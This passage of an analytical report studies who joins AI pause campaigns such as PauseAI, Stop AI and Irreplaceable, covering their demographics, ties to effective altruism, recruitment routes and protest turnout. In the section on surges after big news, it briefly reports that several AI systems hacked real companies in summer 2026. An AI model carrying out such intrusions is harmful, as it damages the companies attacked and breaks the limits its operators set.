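The 2019 results also suggest why protesters can have little experience even when their leaders have a lot. A small group of people with backgrounds in climate campaigns, human rights and the Occupy movement planned Extinction Rebellion, and people with much less experience then joined its protests. Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable began in much the same way. If PauseAI's account is right, its first chapters were different because their organisers were beginners too. The evidence is just strong enough to support this contrast between founders, whose histories are fairly well known.

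PauseAI's lawful marches are better compared with the Big One, and Stop AI's blockades with the protests of 2019. Extinction Rebellion's crowd was older at the Big One than in 2019, and the share of people under 25 had almost halved. The change of tactics may have caused this, but many young activists could also have lost interest or moved to other groups in the four years between the surveys.

People who face charges can also differ from the rest of the crowd. Of the 213 people charged after the April 2019 protest whom Saunders and her co-authors studied, about 32% were 56 or older, compared with 23% of the people interviewed in the street. Men made up 53% of those charged, although most of the protesters that month were women. Kaufmyn's age is therefore very weak evidence about the other members of Stop AI.

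Free time matters too. In 2019 about a quarter of Extinction Rebellion's protesters were self-employed, compared with 15% of British workers, and many others were retired, studying or working part-time. Sociologists use the term "biographical availability" for how much room a person's life leaves for protest. PauseAI tried to create such room by appealing for €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month each. It said this would let someone who can spare only a few hours at weekends "dedicate real time" to the campaign. The table of activists includes a freelance writer, a student and a retired teacher, as the theory would predict. But the search behind the table asked for students and retired people, so their presence is little evidence for the theory.

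On ethnicity, police records for 1,143 people arrested in April 2019 show 90% who identified as white, and about 5% who did not state their ethnicity. Among those who did, the share was:

1,032 ÷ (1,143 − 54) = 0.948, or about 95%

The figure for the whole population of England and Wales was 86%. The 2023 crowd was more diverse, although Black and Asian people were still under-represented. There are no comparable figures for pause activists. Their groups grew partly out of technology and EA circles rather than the British environmental movement, so they may not follow the same pattern.

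The table cannot be used to test the common expectation that the pause movement has more technologists than the climate movement, because 19 activists are too few and the news search terms included developers. Five of the 19, about a quarter, have a technical background. This is slightly more than among the climate protesters in 2023, when just under a fifth were technical professionals such as IT workers, engineers and scientists.

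Pause activists may differ more from climate protesters in their politics. In 2023, 82% of the climate protesters placed themselves clearly on the left, whereas support for an AI pause in the American poll hardly varied by party. PauseAI tries to appeal across the political spectrum and has sympathisers on both sides. But many people who sympathised with climate activists never marched, so pause protesters may not share the political mix of their sympathisers, and nobody has surveyed them on how they vote.

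The 2023 survey also gives an idea of how misleading volunteered information can be. Of the people interviewed in the street, 39.5% had been to an Extinction Rebellion protest before. Of those who filled in the online questionnaire, 60.5% had. If the interviews were representative, people with earlier experience were more likely to respond by a factor of:

(60.5 ÷ 39.5) ÷ (39.5 ÷ 60.5) ≈ 2.3

All these people had received the same leaflet on the same days. Pause activists who write long comments on LessWrong or agree to a newspaper profile have selected themselves far more strongly, and there are no street interviews to correct for this bias. The table of cases therefore probably contains too many committed people and too few who came once with a friend.

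## Ties to effective altruism and the technology industry

Many of the best-known pause activists have some connection with EA or the technology industry, but the kind of connection varies. An activist may once have worked for an EA organisation or in AI, may have heard of the campaign through an EA group or website, or may think about the problem as effective altruists do. When Elmore said that PauseAI was not part of EA, one effective altruist was "extremely surprised", because people promoted it on an EA site, its goal was central to EA and its founder had a background in EA. But many activists have only one of these ties. Some ties are also financial, as the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder, and staff of both PauseAI and PauseAI US ask for donations on sites that effective altruists read.

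### Three leaders and the people they recruit

Elmore has the closest personal tie to EA. She used to work at Rethink Priorities, the EA research group that in 2023 polled Americans about a pause, and she wrote a series of posts there on sparing rodents from poison. Elmore says she was ready to leave partly because she had lost confidence in wild animal welfare as a cause. She also doubts that her work was unusually valuable even within that field.

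Elmore's reasons for switching causes were typical of effective altruism, which encourages people to move to causes where they could do more good and to look for neglected work. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, she describes a duty to protect sentient creatures, including animals. After the 2023 pause letter, she saw an approach "that wasn't being tried".

Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, came from AI safety research. In 2024 he explained his campaigning to other effective altruists, and one of them asked how low the risk would have to be for AI development to continue. Miller answered that he would accept roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model, given the benefits. He guessed that GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, carried about that much risk, so he would have been content to see it released and then pause. Another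 reader worked out what this meant for people alive at the time:

8 billion people ÷ 10,000 = 800,000 expected deaths

The reader called this "wild". Someone else defended Miller, saying that he was weighing AI against other threats to civilisation and that any such comparison involves enormous numbers of lives. Few campaigners outside EA would discuss their demand like this, so Miller shares EA's way of reasoning as well as some of its worries.

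Fournes comes from the technology industry, where he spent about ten years in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. He has also worked in quantitative finance. In 2023 he became convinced that the race to build superintelligence was the most urgent danger of the time, and he spent about six months working out where he could have the most impact. EA asks its adherents to consider the same question, but Fournes doesn't say he ever belonged to the movement. The appeal he wrote with da Rui is full of EA vocabulary, such as "highest-EV" (highest expected value), but this is weak evidence about his own beliefs because they were writing for donors who use those terms.

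Some of PauseAI's local organisers also come from EA. Da Rui and Fournes write that in Germany, the leader of a new local group either emerges from the existing volunteers or is recruited through outreach to EA and AI safety communities. They don't say how many come each way.

People can arrive through these channels without having worked in EA or AI. The maths teacher who co-founded PauseAI Australia learned about AI risk mainly from posts on LessWrong. One reader of Miller's explanation decided to join the next protest in New York. The software developer who went to PauseCon Brussels learned about AI risk from podcasts. He considered what he called "the EA route", taking a well-paid job and donating the money, but decided he was unlikely to get such a job now that AI was replacing developers.

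### The communities they recruit from

Two surveys from 2024 describe people in the EA and AI safety circles where PauseAI recruits, but neither sampled pause activists.

In the 2024 EA Survey, run by Rethink Priorities, about 18% of respondents said they first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew and 16% from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Fewer than 10% first heard of it through LessWrong, down from 39% in the 2014 survey. In 2024, 59% said 80,000 Hours had helped them get involved, more than named any other source. It was still the most common answer, at 53%, after excluding respondents whom 80,000 Hours had referred to the survey.

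The survey also compared people who were deeply involved in EA with those who were less so:

| What helped them get involved | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 62% | 56% |
| Personal contact with effective altruists | 61% | 27% |
| An EA group | 41% | 19% |
| The EA Forum | 23% | 11% |

These results suggest two reasons why EA might produce fewer protesters than expected, given its members' worries about AI. Many people enter EA through career advice, so they are likely to see the problem as a question of which job to take. The most committed members also tend to have friends in EA, and some effective altruists work for AI companies, so protesting outside an AI company may mean protesting against a friend's employer. The survey had no questions about protest, so both explanations are guesses.

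Among men, 24% said LessWrong had helped them get involved in EA, compared with 11% of women. A pause group that recruited mainly on LessWrong would probably attract more men than one that recruited through local EA groups.

The other survey, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), covers about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop work at AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research. Most respondents were under 30, and 84% were men. About 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative.

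Roughly two-thirds of the researchers Berg and colleagues recruited seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. This is a high figure for a group that included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but it includes support for slowing down, which is a much weaker demand than a pause. The researchers also tended to disagree that people should avoid safety research that might make AI more capable. Almost all of them were recruited through a post on LessWrong, so people who never read the site are largely missing.

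PauseAI had many potential sympathisers among alignment researchers in 2024, but most of them already had jobs working on the problem and did not need to become activists to do so. One technical safety researcher, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, praised the Australian chapter's focus on extinction but said they would leave advocacy to others because they did not "mix well with the neurotypicals". An Australian volunteer replied that the chapter's meetings with politicians depended on technical safety research.

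AI safety may also be growing less dependent on EA. Someone familiar with the field in Australia and New Zealand guessed that about three-quarters of newcomers there did not come from EA. If this is true elsewhere, a pause group could recruit heavily from AI safety circles and still gain few effective altruists.

### Are most of PauseAI's people techno-optimists?

PauseAI says on its FAQ page that most people in the group consider themselves techno-optimists and that many are involved in AI development, but it gives no figures. The group was answering a question about whether its members are just scared of new technology, so it had an obvious reason to emphasise those who like technology.

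The first half of the claim is plausible for some leaders. Miller described himself as "very bullish" about the benefits of an AI that shared human goals, and thought curing ageing was worth some risk. People like him want a pause because they expect AI to be powerful, and they want its benefits later.

It is less clear that this describes most members. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. Some of them may love technology, but someone who joins because a chatbot took their work is unlikely to be a techno-optimist. Da Rui and Fournes themselves list being mistaken for Luddites among the ways the movement could fail. One of their warning signs is "supporters self-describing in anti-tech terms", which suggests they think the movement could have such supporters.

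The claim about AI development is more doubtful. Five of the 19 activists in the earlier table have a technical background, such as IT automation or ordinary software development, but none is known to have built frontier AI. The developer from PauseCon wrote, "I am a normal guy. I could not work in AI safety," and said that PauseAI gave him a way to help anyway.

Current employees of leading AI companies would find PauseAI US especially awkward to join. One of its staff members argues that working for these companies is morally wrong, whether in research, sales or design. The international PauseAI may be more welcoming.

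The FAQ seems to date from late 2023, when PauseAI was a small network that recruited on a chat server. The FAQ's description was probably fair then, and may still fit many of the organisers. But the group has since grown far beyond that network, and without figures there is no good reason to assume the description fits its members today. PauseAI could check whether it does by adding two questions to its sign-up form.

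### Why some activists keep their distance from EA

Elmore still identifies with EA's principles and says they led her to this work. But she has told other effective altruists that she increasingly dislikes the community and finds it "a drag on my work". In her view, they demand a lot of her and contribute little. She also suspects many of them dismiss public campaigning, however effective it might be, because they "aesthetically prefer desk work". She called this a betrayal of values she had thought they shared.

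A newcomer to EA had a kinder explanation for the same behaviour. They thought effective altruists tended to be cerebral and unassuming, and that the movement rarely attracted the outspoken people who join Extinction Rebellion. On this view, EA has few natural protest organisers, even if most of its members approve of protests.

Elmore's more serious charge is that the average effective altruist is complicit in "safetywashing", or helping AI companies look more careful than they are. She compares AI safety to the abolition of slavery and argues that neither should depend on voluntary promises from the guilty parties.

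PauseAI also has a practical reason to keep some distance from EA. It is a coalition, and Elmore says it welcomes people who fear for their jobs or distrust AI companies, whether or not they accept EA's principles. One sympathiser warned that if EA seemed to be behind everything, people might take the coalition's other members for a front.

This reason grew stronger in autumn 2026, when EA drew opposing criticisms. The Trump administration accused it of promoting AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that EA has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom many consider a key figure in EA's early days, now denies any link to it, according to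 eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Some people could now see a pause group that is too close to EA as a doomsday sect, while others could see it as friendly to the industry.

Stop AI goes further than Elmore and is openly hostile to EA. Even without that hostility, the two would struggle to cooperate, because Stop AI's plan to destroy existing models would end much of the safety research that EA donors fund, which needs capable models to study.

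### What effective altruists say against the activists

Many effective altruists doubt that protest suits a problem like this one. One of them argued to Miller in 2024 that protest has worked best against simple and widespread oppression, while progress on complicated technical questions has usually come from well-informed insiders. In the critic's view, the environmental movement had good science and a just cause, but it also fought nuclear power and genetically modified crops, perhaps doing so much harm that its overall effect is uncertain. The critic contrasted it with RAND, an American research institute whose sober analysts shaped nuclear strategy without protesting. The critic would rather have more insiders in think tanks, governments and companies.

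Miller called this probably the best argument against PauseAI. In reply, he cited other movements, including the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement. He also thought AI was an easier problem than climate change, because a pause asks most people to give up very little and the demand is in the group's name. He added that experts had warned carefully about pandemics for years before Covid, and governments had still failed to prepare.

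Miller and his critic both picked movements that suited their case, so the historical examples don't settle much. Miller's point about pandemics is stronger because it tests his critic's alternative, expert advice, which can fail when no voters are demanding that politicians take it. But "pause" is a less simple demand than he suggests. Governments would have to agree on which systems to stop and how to check for cheating, and a crowd can't do much to answer those questions.

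Miller also argued that only emotional appeals persuade large numbers of people, and that insisting on perfect reasoning would make it ten times harder for a movement to recruit. Effective altruists would find this hard to accept. He thought leaders could form a coalition with, for example, artists who had lost work, and stay honest by saying that they themselves cared mostly about extinction. His critic wanted to keep strict standards of reasoning and doubted that relaxing them would make the movement more effective.

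Others think a public movement could backfire. A LessWrong commenter passed on a worry from a private group chat that industry might take over the movement and steer it towards rules that protect the biggest AI companies. Someone in the chat preferred quiet diplomacy. Another commenter pointed out that companies can capture a regulator no matter how it came about, so the argument counts against almost any attempt to regulate AI. This seems right, although a small group of negotiators may be harder to take over than a crowd.

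One effective altruist who was worried about AI objected to the pause itself. They thought a pause aimed at large companies would miss independent researchers and hobbyists, who might find ways to build dangerous systems with far less computing power. The same person also wanted governments to have stronger AI to defend people against its misuse. Wiblin gives a reason to target companies for now: building superintelligence requires tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit at known locations. A big enough discovery by a hobbyist would undermine his argument, but nobody can predict whether one will come.

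The disagreement about working for AI companies is largely about whether a company would build the same systems without its safety staff, and whether those staff change what it does. Someone who believes both can see a safety job at Anthropic as one of the most useful careers available. Elmore thinks such jobs help keep the race going, because they make it easier for a company to recruit and to reassure the public.

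This argument has become personal. Dave Kasten, the commenter who refuses to donate to PauseAI US while Elmore is there, says she attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and likened him to a supporter of slavery. He also says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, publicly opposed her attacks on Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic. Kasten says he has asked both PauseAI organisations to oppose such attacks and both have refused. Even so, he has told people who share PauseAI US's values that donating to it makes sense.

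Alvaro Cuba of PauseAI US replied that people who join AI companies otherwise hear little but praise on social media, so some scepticism is valuable. The reader who liked many of Elmore's posts partly agreed. They had found it useful to consider whether they and their friends were "complicit in evil", even if they ended up rejecting the idea. This is a fair defence of criticising people for the work they do, but it does not address Kasten's complaint that Elmore attacked him for attending a conference.

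### Signs of change in late 2026

By mid-2026 it had become easier for people in AI safety to support a pause in public. Anthropic had said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development. The commenter from CeSIA thought recent announcements from the three leading companies made this a "particularly low-cost moment" to speak up.

In November 80,000 Hours, which many effective altruists credit with getting them involved, asked the general public for help. Wiblin still thinks changing jobs is the best option for anyone who can do it. He advises everyone else to tell friends and colleagues about their worries, post their views repeatedly on social media, and write to, call and visit their elected representatives. He argues that there are far too few AI insiders to show politicians what ordinary people think, and that "only a broad movement of people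 around the world can do it". PauseAI has been saying much the same since 2023, although Wiblin wants governments to develop superintelligence carefully, which need not involve a complete halt.

Some effective altruists have also turned against Anthropic. They joined AI ethicists and even accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, in signing a statement that accuses the company of using "safety branding" while racing ahead. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, notes that the statement is vague enough for almost anyone to sign. The signatures show that some effective altruists will now criticise Anthropic in public, but they don't commit the signatories to supporting a pause.

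Other effective altruists resent the association with extinction warnings. Olvera (2026) says in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many members, including some who work in AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. She would rather people knew the movement for its work on malaria and housing. She gives no figure for how many members agree with her.

Katja Grace, known for surveying AI researchers about the future of their field, has been arguing with the cautious people around her. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she writes that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. She also thinks that involving the public is not very dangerous, although some of her acquaintances seem to regard it as "a kind of wild and crazy god". The post was popular on LessWrong, with a vote-based score of 398.

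Two weeks later she published a plan for a mass membership group called Firebell. According to Grace (2026), in *Memo*, people would join by endorsing a statement that calls AI an emergency and a grave danger to humanity. Their main task would be to spread the alarm and recruit others. They could do this by talking to their families at Thanksgiving, wearing bell earrings, or ringing bells outside AI companies or across a city at eight every evening. A leaderboard might show who had recruited the most members.

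Firebell would ask less of newcomers than PauseAI asks of its volunteers, and might not ask them to support a pause. It might therefore suit effective altruists who are alarmed about AI but dislike protests. In late November, Grace had not settled the statement's wording and was still asking readers whether they would join.

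## How people come to join

People who end up organising for a pause usually get there in several steps. They come across the argument that advanced AI is dangerous and find it convincing. Something then prompts them to contact a group, and they do one small thing for it and eventually take on a regular role. Many stop partway, and some skip steps or take them in a different order. Nobody has followed a set of newcomers through the whole process, so the best evidence is a handful of first-person accounts, one survey of the audience at a public talk, and what organisers have noticed about the people who turn up.

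### From podcasts to full-time work

The software developer who went to PauseCon Brussels gave the most complete account, in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's fundraising post. In 2025 he listened to many podcasts about AI and became convinced that it might soon match or surpass people. He doesn't mention acting on this belief that year.

In January 2026 he came across a recording of a talk that Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI start-up Conjecture, gave at PauseAI's first conference. It "convinced me to finally get off my ass and do something," he writes, and it gave him hope. He joined PauseAI's Discord server, where people welcomed him and invited him to online meetups. In February he travelled to Brussels and met people in real life who shared his concern for the first time. He then quit his job and has volunteered full-time since March. He lists organising, social media and outreach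 as work that needs doing.

The podcasts had already convinced him of the danger, and the talk seems to have convinced him that he could do something about it. Fournes, who went through a similar change, told a newcomer that it took him more than 30 years to snap out of cynicism and realise that one person can change the course of history. Another argument about extinction would probably have made little difference to people like these.

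About 60 volunteers whom the developer had never met also helped bring him into the movement. They attended the first PauseCon, in London in June 2025, where Leahy gave his talk. According to PauseAI UK, the event inspired one of them, Didier Coeurnelle, to start and fund the Brussels conference. A conference can therefore recruit people who didn't attend it, and a count of its attendees would miss them.

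The comment describes going from watching a video to full-time work in about two months, which few newcomers have probably done. People who watched the same talk and did nothing further don't write comments about it, and this one appeared under an appeal for money. But it gives dates and names the video, so it is much more useful than the usual statement that someone joined because they cared.

### Other ways in

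Other people have become organisers nearly as fast. The leader of PauseAI's Spanish chapter joined in 2025 and was running it by mid-2026. A first action can be small. One volunteer in Tasmania wrote a single letter to their member of parliament, who offered a meeting. The volunteer asked a more experienced campaigner to go instead.

Sloan, the novelist who marched with Stop the AI Race in July 2026, had been thinking about AI for ten years. He believes the world would benefit from a pause, even if the danger is smaller than the most pessimistic people think. He joined the march because of its demand, and was impressed that the protest had "an actual objective" that companies could conceivably meet. Anthropic had published a similar position, saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

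Sloan's post doesn't mention any contact with the group before the march or any role in it afterwards. He may have read about the march and turned up. A narrow demand suits someone like him, though it would probably disappoint a person who wants a permanent ban.

Another participant was already convinced that AI was dangerous before he attended his first protest. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about extinction from AI, and had helped with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. In April 2026, he attended PauseAI US's conference and protest in Washington in a personal capacity. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, he writes that he agreed with the group's platform more than online arguments had led him to expect. The lobbying workshop taught polite, professional conversation,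 and nobody encouraged volunteers to shout at people on social media. The protest made him keener to attend others.

Experienced campaigners can join in senior roles. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, became worried about advanced AI and then found Humans in Control, the group that Gates had started in January 2026. He worked closely with the team and became the group's executive director in August, as Humans in Control (2026) announced.

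### What it takes to be convinced

Groups work hard to persuade people that AI is dangerous. PauseAI UK asks its local groups to give a standard talk repeatedly to different audiences. Humans in Control planned a day of presentations in towns and cities across the United States for 14 November 2026.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested whether one such event changed minds. In March 2026, Soares spoke about the book at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

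Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 of them. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Newcomers moved the most:

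| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 60% is only nine people. If the whole group were a random sample of such newcomers, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to over four-fifths. The share of experts who raised their estimate could be as high as about 30%. The two ranges don't quite overlap, so newcomers and experts probably do differ.

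The experts did not start with higher estimates than the others, so their estimates still had room to rise. The most likely explanation is that they already knew the arguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have engaged more with the counterarguments, such as the idea that systems trained on human writing might understand human values better. But only two experts lowered their estimate, which is very weak evidence that the event made experts less worried.

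The result is weak evidence of how the general public would react, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys. Most of the "newcomers" therefore knew little about the arguments but were probably already worried.

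There are other reasons for caution. Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and then co-wrote the study of its effects. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they were the least impressed, the results exaggerate the change. Some attendees may also have felt they ought to report more worry after the talk, even anonymously. The survey had no question about whether attendees planned to act, and someone's answer can rise from 50% to 70% without leading them to do anything.

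For recruitment, gathering worried people in one room may matter more than persuading them. PauseAI UK finds it easier to get sign-ups for a conference than for a protest, so it invites people who register for a conference to sign up for a protest held around the same time. A commenter on its annual review gave some figures for what happens next. In June 2025 more than 100 people signed up for a protest outside Google DeepMind and about 75 came. For the February 2026 march, 227 people registered on PauseAI's page. The march drew about 300, and PauseAI UK says half of them came with PauseAI:

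150 marchers ÷ 227 registrations = 0.66, or about two-thirds

Some of those marchers had probably never registered, so the true share is likely lower. But it must be far above the 5% or less estimated for September's general sign-ups.

There is less evidence that a protest itself changes minds. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who joined the February march because of AI's present harms came to support a pause "of their own accord" at the assembly afterwards. A participant disputed this in the comments, saying that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns. The participant didn't think anyone had changed their mind. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march. The participant's account is more convincing because it describes what happened in the room.

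### Friends, strangers and search engines

Sociologists would expect most activists to have joined through someone they knew. David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson argued this in *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), and Doug McAdam found that personal ties also mattered among applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign. Da Rui and Fournes draw on this research in their plans for PauseAI. They want each organiser to train others, who then spread the message among their own friends and colleagues.

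A friend in the movement may not be enough, though. McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen examined these ties in *Specifying the Relationship Between Social Ties and Activism* (1993). As da Rui and Fournes summarise it, a tie tends to draw people in when joining supports how they already see themselves, and other ties can discourage them. A mother might have a friend in PauseAI who tells her that worried parents belong there, and five colleagues who find the whole subject embarrassing. Her decision would depend on the balance of these influences. This is one reason PauseAI tries to look mainstream, since joining is easier if your colleagues don't think it's eccentric.

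Damon Centola's *How Behavior Spreads* (2018) explains why reaching millions of people may produce few activists. People can pick up news from a single contact, but they usually take up demanding or controversial behaviour only after seeing several people they trust do it. Centola calls this complex contagion.

Suppose nobody will go to a protest about human extinction until two of their friends are going. Ten activists in the same climbing club could then recruit everyone who is friends with at least two of them, but ten activists in ten different cities would recruit nobody, however many friends each had. Easy actions, such as signing a petition, can still spread through strangers and social media.

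At first, pause activists don't seem to fit this theory well. The developer found PauseAI through a video and had never met anyone in person who shared his concern. The Australian maths teacher relied mainly on LessWrong, although some private discussions helped. PauseAI UK says its well-known name and high search ranking make it grow automatically as more people worry about AI. It calls AI companies and the progress of AI its "most effective marketing tool".

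One reason may be that until recently hardly anyone could have had a friend in the movement. If Britain had 1,000 active campaigners, and each knew 300 adults whom none of the others knew, then:

1,000 × 300 = 300,000 people would know a campaigner, or about one in 180 British adults

In 2023 the chance of knowing someone in an AI pause group was close to zero. A new movement has to find its first members among strangers. If the theory that people join movements through personal ties is right, the share who join through friends should rise as the groups grow.

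The accounts also overrepresent people who joined alone. Several come from comments on LessWrong, whose readers are more likely than most people to have come across the argument online. Someone who joined because her sister took her to a march has less to write about and less reason to post it there.

The theory better explains what happened after the developer's first contact. Podcasts and a video were enough to get him to take the easy step of joining a chat server. He quit his job only after weeks of online meetups and a conference full of people who felt as he did, as complex contagion would predict for such a big step. Sloan's case fits too, because marching on a sunny afternoon takes little commitment, and he mentions nobody who persuaded him to go. But two cases can't establish the pattern, and the developer may have travelled to Brussels because he was already close to quitting.

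Da Rui is deputy director of PauseAI UK and co-wrote the post that stresses personal ties, so she presumably sees no conflict between the two accounts. The simplest way to reconcile them is that people first find the movement through searches and news, and other members then get them more involved.

Some organisers approach strangers in person. At the Washington conference, one described talking to people in the queue for a music festival, and others immediately planned to copy the idea. Another ran a petition stall where passers-by saw "AI" on the banner and asked whether the stall was for or against it. Many signed as soon as they heard "anti-AI" or "pro-human", so their signatures don't show that they had heard the case for a pause.

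### Surges after big news

In PauseAI UK's simple model of its growth, each person needs a certain amount of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI, and these thresholds form a bell curve across the population. As AI improves, more people reach their threshold.

On a bell curve, this growth is very fast at first and then slows. If the evidence rises in steps of one standard deviation, the share of people convinced might go from 0.1% to 2.3%, then 16%, then 50%. The first step multiplies the share by about 17, the second by seven and the third by three. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so the number of concerned people may have less room to multiply than PauseAI UK hopes, though the number of activists could still multiply many times.

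The model describes steady growth, but some of the largest jumps in interest came after particular events. The first followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the open letter of March 2023. It brought in a small number of people, some of whom became leaders, including Meindertsma, Elmore and Fournes. There are no sign-up figures for comparison because the groups barely existed then.

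The second was supposed to be the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. PauseAI told newsletter readers that the coming weeks might raise awareness of the risk more than anything since the open letter, and PauseAI UK held a launch party in London with ControlAI. PauseAI UK later called the party a highlight of its year but reported no rise in sign-ups.

Turnout in London doesn't show a surge after the book either. PauseAI brought about 75 people in June 2025 and about 150 in February 2026. The number doubled in eight months, close to the long-run average doubling time of seven months that PauseAI UK gives. The book may still have mattered in other ways, such as giving Soares a reason to speak at Harvard.

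Turnout grew much faster after that. PauseAI's rally in November 2026 drew around 900 people, six times its share of the February march, which is equivalent to doubling about every three and a half months. Some people may have come with other groups, and two events are too few to establish a trend, but the increase is large enough that something other than steady growth probably caused it.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September may have prompted people to join. His post warning about extinction had more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about 1 million views in its first 48 hours.

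The message had hardly changed, so the audience must have been readier to hear it. Several AI systems had hacked real companies that summer. In August the campaign group WeMove Europe had already used one of these incidents to promote *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition for a temporary pause on dangerous systems. Coxon's resignation was probably a trigger for many people already worried by earlier news.

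PauseAI was also lucky, because it had just finished training new organisers when Coxon resigned. In *PauseCon London 26 applications now open*, it had invited people who were ready to go beyond "writing or reading posts" to a free conference on 5 and 6 September, two days before the resignation.

That summer, Da Rui and Fournes had written about what Mark and Paul Engler call "the moment of the whirlwind" in *This Is an Uprising* (2016), when a single event brings in far more people than a movement normally has. Only a movement that is ready can make use of them. When such a moment came, Fournes described an "explosion of interest" and urged people who worked in AI safety to drop everything for a few days and contact politicians and journalists. He also wrote that the campaign groups were "capacity constrained" and needed help.

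The only sign-up figure for PauseAI from those weeks is the "tens of thousands" that a local newspaper reported for Britain. Some sign-ups involve very little. Irreplaceable's *Does This AI Researcher's Warning Worry You?* (2026) quoted an Anthropic researcher's fears and asked whether readers were now more worried, yes or no. Anyone who answered might receive updates from the group. On 22 September the page showed 122 "signers" towards a goal of 5,000, and the count seems to include people who answered no.

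### Recruiting through other organisations

Irreplaceable launched in August 2026, so it had little time to build a membership before its national walkout on 20 October. Instead it worked with organisations that already had members. It started with 18 partners, and a later version of its page listed 22, including the Campus Climate Network and New York Communities for Change. Irreplaceable also used the page to invite anyone to host a walkout.

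Supporters of these partners could skip the usual steps of searching for a group and deciding whether to trust it, because an organisation they already knew was asking them to come. They didn't need to fear extinction either, because Irreplaceable quoted warnings from Coxon, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman alongside complaints about lost jobs, surveillance and damage to the climate.

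At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, someone could hear the argument, find a group and volunteer for a role in a single evening. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026) is the sign-up form for a workshop held there a week before the walkout. The workshop was about jobs, democracy and inequality, and its description didn't mention extinction. The form acknowledged that many people felt "discouraged or powerless" and invited them to help organise the walkout. People signing up could also say whether they wanted an ongoing role, which could mean leading or just attending and listening.

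The form also included a question about how people had heard about the workshop, with options such as a poster, several kinds of group email and word of mouth. The answers would test the theory about personal ties, but the organisers have not published them.

Students were a large part of the walkout. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) covered the preparations in Massachusetts. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students from different majors took part at the State University of New York's Purchase campus, which suggests that recruitment reached well beyond computer science. Students are also easy to bring together because they share buildings, mailing lists and friends, as Centola's theory requires.

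Irreplaceable hoped to repeat the success of the campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race, which filled New York's Central Park with a million people in June 1982. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, also looked to that campaign for lessons. The walkout was tiny by comparison. If all 50 rallies drew about two dozen people, like the one that KQED covered in San Francisco, the total was:

24 × 50 = 1,200 people

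The real number could easily be two or three times that, since some campuses had better turnout. Even so, turnout was small for 22 partner organisations. An organisation can endorse a walkout quickly, but its members still have to decide to go, and many of them had probably joined for a cause other than AI.

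## What activists say moves them

Many pause activists say they campaign because they are afraid that AI will kill everyone, including the people they love. Some feel a duty to act, or have concluded that campaigning is the most useful thing they can do. Others say campaigning gives them company and makes them feel less helpless. Many are also angry about lost jobs, copied art and the power of a few companies. One person can easily have all of these reasons.

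Most of the evidence is what activists have told reporters or each other. It shows which motives exist but is much weaker evidence of how common each one is.

### Fear and duty

Laiba Rehman told Huck that after losing her religious faith, she couldn't stop thinking that she and everyone she loved had only one lifetime. She wanted to cure death, and started studying biology alongside her astrophysics degree at the University of Leicester to look for a way to extend human life. As she learned more about AI, she became convinced that it could wipe out humanity long before she grew old.

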